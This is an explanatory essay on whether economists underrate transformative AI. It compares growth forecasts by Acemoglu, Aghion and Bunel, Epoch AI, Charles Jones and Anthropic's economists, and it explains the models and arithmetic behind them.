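# The claim that mainstream economists underrate transformative AI

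## What the claim says, who makes it, and whether economists ignore AGI

Economists who forecast the effect of artificial intelligence on growth usually predict a modest increase, often well under one percentage point a year. A loose group of critics, including some economists, thinks these forecasts badly underrate the technology. They argue that the standard forecast treats AI as another invention like electricity or the computer, when it might become a general substitute for human workers. An economy that can manufacture its own workers could grow many times faster than any economy ever has.

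GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in an economy's total output, adjusted for inflation. In the United States it has recently been about 2 to 2.5%. Differences between rates are given in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 3% is one percentage point. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Transformative AI means AI whose economic effect is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it amounts to AGI. Explosive growth is growth far above anything in history, and most writers set the threshold at 30% a year. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the name "normal technology" to the opposing view that AI will spread and bring benefits slowly, as electricity and computers did.

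Critics tend to state their complaint as a single thing, but it contains three charges:

1. Economists ignore AGI. The possibility never enters their analysis.
2. Economists do think about future AI, but assume it will be able to do too little.
3. Economists expect too little growth even from very capable AI.

One can check the first charge by reading what economists write. The second is about technology, where economists have no special expertise, and the third is about economics, where AI researchers have none. One charge can also apply to a person when the others don't. Someone who thinks AGI would bring explosive growth but is sixty years away will forecast ordinary growth for the next decade. So will someone who expects highly capable AI by 2030 but thinks it won't affect GDP much. Telling them apart requires a conditional forecast, which assumes a stated event such as rapid AI progress.

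### The size of the gap

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluator METR, lists fourteen forecasts. Those from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD are near the bottom, with Goldman Sachs somewhat higher. The forecasts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and from the research group Epoch AI, are far above all of these.

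| Forecast | Added growth per year, in percentage points | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | US TFP over ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP to 2035 |
| IMF, 2025 | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labour productivity in the most exposed rich countries |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | US labour productivity, over ten years of widespread use |
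| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | A scenario with full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30 | World output in Epoch's model, at its default settings |

An economy that grows at 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years. Acemoglu estimates that AI would add less than 1% to that. At 30% a year, the economy would grow to nearly fourteen times its starting size over the same period.

The table somewhat exaggerates the gap. Its rows mix different measures and places, and Cunningham enters the two top figures as additions to normal growth when they are total growth rates within a scenario. Also, not everyone near the top believes the number next to their name. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years, and expects growth of that kind to take longer.

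Differences in the table can reflect what the AI is assumed to do, not just whether the forecaster is an economist or an AI insider. Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, appears twice in Cunningham's list. In May 2023 he and two other economists estimated that generative AI, as a tool that makes office workers more productive, might add 2.8 points a year. Ten months later he and Suh got 18% by assuming a machine that could eventually do every task.

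Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, have since produced a similar range of growth estimates from a single model. They get less than half a percentage point of extra growth by 2030 if AI changes modestly, and growth of 15% a year if AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then. So much of the gap is probably a disagreement about AI's capabilities, which is the second charge.

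### Which critic makes which charge

Korinek set out his case in an April 2025 San Francisco Fed talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He traces economic history through what was scarce. Before industrialisation it was land, which nobody could make more of, and most people lived at subsistence. Then capital took land's place, and because people can always build more machines, labour became the bottleneck. Production needs labour, but its supply grows slowly, which limits how much progress elsewhere can add. Workers benefited greatly from this, and by some measures they now earn about twenty times what they did at the start of industrialisation. If machines come to match human minds, people could manufacture labour too, and it would lose its special position. Physical work would follow once robots are good enough.

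He does not claim to know that this will happen. He offers three scenarios: business as usual, in which AI gives a boost like the internet's; AGI within 10 to 20 years; and AGI within two to five years. He says many people believe in the first, but he wants economists to prepare for all three. Even after AGI, he expects the full effect to take several years to appear in growth rates, because the digital part of the economy is initially small and robotics would cause delays.

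Korinek does make the first charge, but mostly about the past. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview with Sablik (2025), he said that until very recently "almost nobody took this possibility seriously", and that a growing number of economists now do. He has since gone on leave to head a research group on transformative AI at Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. His employer therefore has a stake in the answer, though he held these views before he took the job.

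Epoch AI makes the third charge. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) added what they knew about AI engineering to a standard macroeconomic model and kept getting large accelerations in growth, even after including obstacles that sceptics had raised. They wrote that they were "increasingly puzzled" by the highly confident sceptics who, they said, dominate the economics profession. But they also think people who are certain of explosive growth are miscalibrated, and they call their model's default path, with 23% growth in 2027, extremely unlikely.

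Potlogea and Ho also argue only against extreme sceptics, by which they mean people who put the chance of 30% growth this century below about 1%. An economist whose best guess for growth over the next decade is 2.3% isn't necessarily one of them, because that economist could make the same forecast while giving explosive growth a 10% chance by 2100. Potlogea and Ho don't say how many economists hold the extreme view.

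People often cite Tyler Cowen of George Mason University in support of the claim. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he called Acemoglu's method "misleading altogether". Acemoglu had counted cost savings on existing tasks, and Cowen objected that this leaves out new goods, new science, and the gains that come when better firms displace the worst ones. But he also mentioned in passing that he would find about 0.7 percentage points a year plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure and nowhere near explosive growth.

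Cowen has since lowered his estimate slightly. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and he attributes this to constraints outside the models rather than to pessimism about the models themselves. He argues that sectors that improve slowly, such as government and universities, tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and that AI will strengthen this tendency. Even if AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, the regulator still has to approve the drugs. Where people and machines work together, the weakest performer may set the pace, and he expects that will soon be the human. He told *The Economist*, in remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), that the better AI gets, the more other limits matter, and that these could be energy, regulation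 or "human stupidity".

After a year of rapid progress in AI, Cowen still expected in May 2026 that AI would lift growth from 2% to 2.5%, and contrasted this with the 20% or 40% he hears in Silicon Valley (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). Two months later, when he interviewed Acemoglu for Conversations with Tyler, Cowen said "I completely reject the crazy utopian or dystopian estimates" and suggested half a point of productivity growth as a reasonable expectation (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026).

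So Cowen thinks Acemoglu's estimate is too low, but he is also a leading example of the economists targeted by the third charge, who accept the predicted AI capabilities but not the predicted growth. Some critics find this combination so odd that they can explain his number only by assuming that AI progress will slow sharply. Cowen replies that half a percentage point of extra annual growth compounds into a very different world within a few decades. After thirty years, the economy would be about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is well worth having but too small a gain to support his description in GDP terms.

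### Why critics think the error is systematic

Critics think something in the discipline pushes all economists' guesses too low. Otherwise, one would expect some of them to guess too high.

The growth record is a likely reason economists doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. American growth has stayed near 2% through electrification, two world wars and the computer, and Cowen argues explicitly from this record. He admits that he can't explain why growth is so smooth, and says that anyone else who can't should distrust predictions far from 2%. Critics answer that he looks at too short a period. Growth was close to zero for most of history, so the trend has broken at least once, when the scarce factor of production changed. This seems right to me, but one break in all of recorded history is weak evidence that another is near. The steady trend ought to lower one's odds of explosive growth,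 but not to zero.

Economists have spent two hundred years telling the public, correctly, that machines do not use up a fixed stock of jobs. Korinek told Sablik that after fighting the fixed-stock fallacy for so long, they find it "difficult to pivot when the facts change". Economists who work on AGI also complain that referees dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk, so a small change to an accepted model is far easier to publish than a model in which machines own firms or reshape what people want. Defenders of the profession reply that there is no data on such a world, and that a technical paper about it would be speculation despite its equations.

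AI safety researchers make a harsher version of the claim, that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. They blame four habits of thought. The first is sorting everything productive into labour or capital. Because AI isn't human, economists classify it as capital and picture something like a factory machine. But an AGI could found a company or teach itself a new trade, which no factory machine can do.

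The second habit is to expect markets to settle at an equilibrium. Economists hold that extra workers find useful things to do in the long run, and that manufactured goods get cheaper as producers make more of them. Both rules would apply to AGI, so making more of it would lower its cost without exhausting demand, and producers would build still more. Economists can reasonably reply that a market can clear every day while supply keeps growing, and that chips and electricity could run short. The critics think AGIs would design their way around shortages, which leaves the two sides disagreeing about how fast supply would grow.

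Third, economists treat GDP as a measure of how much the world has changed. A cheap new technology could transform daily life and barely move GDP if heavily regulated sectors stay expensive. But this also weakens the critics' case, because someone who forecasts 2.5% growth may still expect radical change. Cowen, for one, expects nearly everyone's job to change radically. Last, economists think about trade and forget about force, when a sufficiently powerful AI might do better by taking what it wants. That worry is serious, but it has little to do with whether growth forecasts are too low.

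It is doubtful how much of this comes from economics. Cowen, a favourite target of the argument, expressly denies in his post that more labour, more capital or higher TFP is a good description of AI, so he does not have the first habit. Doubt about superintelligence in the next decade is also common across academia, among people who never took an economics course. The critics say they object to economists who find AGI inconceivable, not to those who think it is far away.

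### Do economists ignore AGI?

As recently as April 2026, one critic of the profession said that probably fewer than a dozen economists take transformative AI seriously. A simple check shows that this is wrong.

The most famous counterexample is also the weakest. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Derr and Wynne, 2025), a short article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts American GDP per person since 1870. From 2024 the line splits into four scenarios that run to 2050, as Moneywise describes: the old trend, a modest boost from AI, and a good and a bad "singularity", the point at which AI progress runs out of human control or comprehension. Output rises towards infinity in the good singularity and falls to zero in the bad one, because humanity dies out. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that neither of these lines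 rests on a model, which is fair. The chart shows little more than that economists at a central bank had heard of the possibility and were willing to print it.

A book from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the leading research network in American economics, is much better evidence. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026) collects sixteen studies from a conference at Stanford in September 2025. Thirty-three people wrote the chapters and eighteen more wrote comments on them. Most are economists, and several are very prominent. Benjamin Jones examines how experiments and regulatory approval would slow research even with unlimited machine intelligence. Pascual Restrepo, a longtime co-author of Acemoglu's, models an economy in which labour's share of income approaches zero. Charles Jones calculates how much to spend on reducing the risk that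 AI kills everyone.

Contributors could write a chapter without believing in its premise. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, quote the instructions that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford gave contributors, which were to "suspend disbelief" and start from the assumption that the technology exists. The chapters are therefore conditional analyses and don't reveal how likely the contributors think that assumption is. Brynjolfsson also told the room that economists "need to radically increase our attention to AI", which implies that he thought they were paying it too little. The effort relies heavily on a few people, and the same three editors also wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which sets out nine "Grand Challenges" from economic growth to safety.

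The same three and Cunningham organised the public statement "We Must Act Now", released on 13 July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it initially, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days the list had grown to nearly 2,000 and included technology executives and at least one historian. The short statement, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), opens with "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It says this could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. It ends by calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the matter now and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions"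 that would steer AI towards complementing people.

The text uses the verbs "may" and "could". A signatory accepts that transformative AI within about a decade is possible enough to prepare for, and that somebody should try to steer it. This is enough to refute the first charge for the signatories, but signing doesn't commit them to a growth rate, a probability, a date for AGI or any particular law. Axios attributed the broad support to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague", and Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, noted that it is neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. Even John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who made the sharpest objection, granted that AI might have big effects. He attacked the idea that policymakers should steer it before they understand it.

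Acemoglu signed the statement because, he said, he wants to redirect AI so that it works for workers and society. He has argued for that for years, and one can want it while expecting little growth. Cowen signed too. Two days after the statement came out, he interviewed Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler. Cowen rejected the utopian estimates in that interview, and Acemoglu said he would now revise his own estimate upward "a little bit, but not radically".

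The part of the first charge that still holds is more about the forecasts than the people. The headline numbers that institutions publish still mostly describe a world without AGI. According to Cunningham's summary, Goldman Sachs left robotics out of its estimate, and Penn Wharton left out new products and new kinds of work. An economist can sign a statement about a second Industrial Revolution and still use those numbers.

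## How Acemoglu reaches a small number

Acemoglu set out his estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in *Economic Policy* the next year. He mentions AGI in the opening pages, and in the conclusion he grants that nobody can rule out AI quickly revolutionising the whole economy. He sets that case aside because he sees no evidence for it yet, so the first charge, that economists ignore AGI, doesn't fit him. He estimates what happens if AI stays a tool that makes some existing work cheaper.

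### The model and the formula

Acemoglu uses a task-based model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. In this model, AI can raise productivity in four ways: taking over tasks from people, helping people do their tasks faster, improving machines at tasks they already do, and creating new tasks. Acemoglu counts only the first two.

To get from single tasks to the whole economy he relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It holds that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by that gain times the activity's share of the economy. If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 10% cheaper to provide, total productivity rises by 0.1%. What the barbers do with the time they save hardly matters. Firms were already producing things in roughly the cheapest way they could, so a small change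 gives them little to gain from reorganising. For AI, the theorem becomes:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu builds each of these two factors from two inputs.

### The four inputs

The first input is the share of work that AI could do at all. Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to go through 19,265 tasks from an American database of occupations and judge how much of each AI could handle, allowing for new software built on top of language models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could handle more than half of it. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he got 20%.

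Next he needed the share of exposed tasks where using AI would be profitable. He took 23% from Svanberg and colleagues, who had studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu admits that applying their figure to all AI is "not an innocuous step", but he had no other source. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of GDP. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, the 23% could rise to 30%, and he reports that this would raise his final result to about 0.9%.

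Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task from experiments. Noy and Zhang found that office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-service workers with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14% faster. The average of the two is 27%. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers finished 55.8% faster, because it tested one very well-defined job of a kind that appeared many times in the AI's training data. Including it would have raised his result to about 0.9%.

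The tasks need equipment as well as labour, and the 27% saving applies only to labour. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so total cost falls by 14.4%. The final step is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% more TFP after ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. With a labour share of 57%, the same calculation gives the 0.71% in the 2024 working paper.

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because firms in a more productive economy also invest more. If the capital stock grows in proportion, Acemoglu estimates that GDP would be 1.16% higher after ten years, or 1.56% higher with a large investment boom. He thinks the TFP figure is the better guide to how much people benefit, because they have to consume less to fund the extra investment.

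He then argues that 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder, because there is no large collection of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI would have to copy what doctors usually do, and would end up about as good as the average doctor. Acemoglu classifies about 27% of the exposed work as hard and assumes that AI saves only 7% of labour cost there. This lowers the TFP gain to 0.53% and the GDP gain to 0.93%. The 7% is a guess, half the customer-service result, and AI may not stay near the human average. But assuming the same saving on hard tasks as on easy ones would raise the TFP gain by only 0.13 percentage points over a decade, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the guess.

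### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (June 2024), Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. The MIT Stone Center's web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the two calculations side by side and lets readers try their own inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
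|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply.

Aghion and Bunel's best correction is to the second input. They point out that 23% is the share of tasks where AI would pay at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get any cheaper for a decade. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that pace the share would reach roughly 50%. They also have a reasonable case for the higher cost saving. They include the programming experiment and note that the customer-service workers' gain rose with practice, from 14% in the first month to about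 25%.

The 60% is harder to defend, although it accounts for more of the gap than any other input. It comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and two task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite put the figure near 20%. Combining Acemoglu's 20% with all of Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives a gain of about 2.3% over ten years, or just over 0.2 percentage points a year. That is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate but still small. Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, which extends from Acemoglu's forecast to something like the electricity boom of the 1920s.

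### What the estimate leaves out

Cowen's main objection is about what Acemoglu's model omits, so better inputs wouldn't resolve it. In his Marginal Revolution post, he argues that a product's price is in effect infinite before someone invents it, so its arrival can be worth far more than a small saving on something people already buy. Acemoglu's core model has only one good, so it can't capture this gain. Cowen's example of a new good was Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters.

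Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving out new tasks and products. They are hard to measure, the AI industry is focused on automation and on making money from personal data, and good new tasks may need new institutions first. He does estimate the effect of harmful ones, such as online manipulation, and suggests they could add 2% to GDP while making people worse off. Cowen replies that Acemoglu never says the gains from good new tasks would be small.

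Cowen is right about this. Acemoglu himself writes that new tasks could matter more than cost savings, and that they were important for electricity and the internet. He calls 0.66% an upper bound, but it covers only the two channels he counts. It is less clear how much the omission matters for growth forecasts, because GDP mostly records what people pay for. A free chatbot that millions enjoy may improve their lives a lot without adding much to GDP.

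Another objection is that the inputs describe AI as it was in 2023. GPT-4 rated the tasks, and the workers in the experiments used GPT-3.5 and other models of that period. Acemoglu argued in a Project Syndicate column that most effects within a decade have to come from existing technologies and improvements to them, and that nobody can predict 20 or 30 years ahead with any confidence. The exposure ratings do allow for some improvement, but he holds the cost savings fixed for ten years, which is strange in a field that changes so quickly. The second charge, that economists assume too little capability, therefore does apply to Acemoglu.

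He also left out slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganise, both of which would make his number smaller. Fewer than 1.5% of American firms had invested in AI in 2019, and he expected small firms to adopt it slowly. Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and one study he cites found that this could take 20 years for digital technology. The 2019 figure predates ChatGPT by three years and is a poor guide to adoption now. The point about reorganising is stronger, and it applies equally to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

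Acemoglu excludes the possibility that AI will transform science, the omission that matters most to believers in explosive growth. He leaves it out because he thinks such large advances are unlikely within ten years. Cowen answers that if the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, the paper is misleading even if literally correct. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their figure may therefore be too low. They expect the gains from cheaper production to stop once every firm has adopted AI, whereas a faster flow of ideas could raise growth permanently.

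### What Acemoglu said in 2026

In the July 2026 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu said he would raise his estimate only "a little bit". Models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024, he explained, but the applications that ordinary businesses need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He would change the numbers but keep the method, and he would still want to counter the industry's "crazy estimates".

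In his formula, better models raise the share of exposed tasks and the saving on each, while slow development of applications holds down the share where firms actually use AI. The one development he named that could change his mind was AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They might help build the missing applications, and small firms might be able to buy them off the shelf within two or three years. He called this a possible "game-changer" but expected progress to remain somewhat slow.

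He gave no new figure. Doubling the old one would give about 0.13 percentage points a year, and he would have to multiply the old one by more than seven to reach the half point Cowen suggested. Replacing the 23% with Aghion and Bunel's 50% would more than double his old figure, so "a little bit" seems too cautious even on his own method.

### Why larger inputs don't produce explosive growth

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy and cuts their total cost by 14.4%. If both figures were much too low, and the true ones were 40% and 30%, TFP would rise by 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, or 12%, over ten years, which is about 1.1 percentage points a year. If investment rose in proportion, as in his own GDP calculation, annual GDP growth would rise by about two points, from 2% to 4%.

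That would be a historic boom, and it would make Acemoglu's forecast look badly wrong, but growth would still be far below 30% a year. So showing that he underrates AI, which isn't very hard, does little to show that explosive growth is coming.

It doesn't show the opposite either, because Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. If AI halved the cost of everything, the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100%. Multiplying a 100% share by a 50% saving gives only 50%. Spending shares also change as costs fall. If a task becomes very cheap but nothing can replace the tasks around it, people end up spending most of their money on those other tasks, and further cuts in the cheap task's cost hardly help. If the cheap task can replace the others, spending shifts towards it and the gains grow. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019)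 extends Hulten's theorem to cover these effects and finds that ease of substitution and the links between industries can matter a great deal.

The Anthropic economists' model shows how large the correction might be. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from the same theorem but solve their equations exactly, because they think the approximation may fail in their more extreme scenarios. In the most extreme one, the simple formula gives 14.4% more TFP by 2030, according to the MIT Stone Center, and the exact solution gives 13.4%. The exact figure is lower because tasks in their model are poor substitutes for one another. GDP still ends up 32% higher, as machines take over work and firms build many more of them. Growth reaches 15% by 2030 because nearly all of this gain comes after 2027. The same gain over a longer period would mean much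 slower growth, so a forecast also depends on how fast AI spreads, which the forecaster must assume separately from the formula.

A more basic limit is that TFP doesn't count growth from adding labour or capital, so Acemoglu's formula has no term for an economy that manufactures its own workers. It also has no term for AI research that improves the next machines, and even generous inputs would leave out both effects.

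## Why AI might or might not cause explosive growth

The case for explosive growth rests on manufactured workers and AI research, the two things missing from Acemoglu's formula. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out this case in detail and considers nine objections to it.

### From AI workers to explosive growth

The argument starts from the bottleneck Korinek describes, which is that people can build more machines but not more workers. Adding machines for the same workers brings diminishing returns. With Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 23%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

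If AI can replace workers in nearly every task, firms can add AI workers by buying more chips, electricity and software. The economy can then reinvest its output in both machines and workers. Returns stop diminishing, and growth depends on how much people save and what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, output would grow by 30% a year if people saved about 20% of their income, as Western countries have done in the past.

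This result needs no new inventions, but it depends heavily on the $15,000 figure. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and a higher estimate that they cite would make each AI worker ten times as expensive and explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. But the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold error would delay the result by less than a decade.

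Research strengthens the argument because any number of people can use an idea at once, so a larger research effort makes everyone more productive. Ideas do get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. But if AI does the research as well as the production, doubling all the inputs doubles output, and the new ideas add another 25%, making output two and a half times as large. That leaves more to reinvest, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth keeps accelerating.

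Erdil and Besiroglu think this loop has run before. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which let them grow more food and raise more children, and growth slowly sped up. Growth stopped speeding up when population growth slowed. AI would restart the loop, because people could again use wealth to add workers. This explanation fits the broad record, although data on ancient economies are poor and some economists attribute most of the growth to institutions.

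### Epoch AI's odds and its model

Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They call odds below 20% unreasonably low. They consider each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth, but several unlikely obstacles can add up.

*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. Besiroglu also thought such AI about 80% likely this century, so his estimates imply a roughly even chance of explosive growth overall. Both forecasters' odds are judgements about how far to trust growth models, not results calculated from them.

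GATE, the Epoch model behind the 23% growth figure for 2027, simulates how investment in chips and software increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when the share reaches 50 to 70%. They also added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

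There are two good reasons to distrust these figures. First, GATE treats a task as automated once AI can do it, even if few firms use the AI, and it doesn't model robotics separately. Second, it implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, which seemed enormous at the time, was a $500 billion commitment. Potlogea and Ho see this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but they admit that investors may see flaws in the model. Flaws in the model seem the more likely explanation. However, GATE also leaves out TFP growth, which pushes its estimates down.

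### The weak-link reply

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, an article for the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones of Stanford writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he expects "weak links" to slow its effect on growth. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, and nobody is 100 million times more productive. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

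How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below one, tasks need each other, and a shortage of any of them limits output. An elasticity of 0.5 is a common choice. Suppose the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks, A and B. At that elasticity:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Both groups start at 1, so output is 1. If AI performs ten times as much of A, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes A free and unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises to 2. Making half of all tasks free therefore only doubles output, however good the AI is. That doubling adds about 7% a year to growth if spread over ten years, and 2.3% if spread over thirty. The same formula explains Jones's claim, in his slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, that infinite software would make people just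 2% richer because software is 2% of GDP.

This example holds inputs fixed, so the workers who used to do A now do nothing. If they all move to B, the amount of B doubles and output quadruples. The table shows both cases.

| Share of tasks that become free | Displaced workers | Output multiplies by | Added growth per year over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay idle | 2 | 7% | 2.3% |
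| 50% | Move to other tasks | 4 | 15% | 4.7% |
| 75% | Stay idle | 4 | 15% | 4.7% |
| 75% | Move to other tasks | 16 | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | Stay idle | 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 90% | Move to other tasks | 100 | 58% | 17% |

Weak links alone don't rule out explosive growth. If three quarters of tasks became free within ten years and the workers moved to the remaining tasks, growth would pass 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point with the same formula, but they admit that "free" is an exaggeration, because all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American workforce.

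If AI automates the last tasks too, output is no longer capped. It can grow as fast as people can build machines, and the original argument applies in full. Automating the last tasks also adds the most to output. With displaced workers idle, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation. Steady automation might therefore produce ordinary growth for decades and then a sudden explosion.

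Clancy's best objection, like Cowen's, is based on past growth. Machines took over dock work, assembly lines and calculation, and the displaced workers moved to other tasks, but growth didn't speed up. He drew on a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which showed that bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required expensive changes around them, while an AI that can do anything a person can do could take over many tasks at once. This reply is good if AI becomes that general, but much weaker if AI can do most office work but not physical work such as plumbing.

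Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much weak links matter. They estimate that 87% of TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. Improving the machines that do a fixed set of tasks adds little growth, because the tasks people still do limit total output.

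They then simulate a future in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If past patterns continue, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, which is impossible in reality and marks where the model breaks down. Even then, the explosion comes only when the last weak links are gone.

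These figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest path that Jones and Tonetti consider. Both sides can use the same equation and still differ this much, mainly because the post predicts earlier automation.

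### Anthropic's three scenarios

Jones is also an author of the Anthropic model, which uses an elasticity of 0.5 and still reaches 15% growth in its extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues get there with these assumptions for 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
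| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Result:** GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Result:** unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario requires very fast adoption. In mid-2026, by the authors' estimates, AI could affect 14% of tasks and did about a tenth of the work in them, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years. The scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, adds that the scenario would probably require AI systems that recursively improve themselves.

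In the paper's scenario, AI takes over office work, firms invest heavily, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. GDP ends up 32% higher, or 21% higher if capital is much harder to expand than assumed. This growth doesn't require robots or a burst of scientific discovery. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, a likely lower bound according to the paper.

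The 15% growth rate is also for a single year during a rapid change. The model stops at 2030, partly because it leaves out advances in robotics, so it can't show whether such growth would last. Cognitive jobs account for about 62% of employment. Once AI had taken over most of that work, physical work would presumably limit further growth.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated the data. More than one reviewer argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

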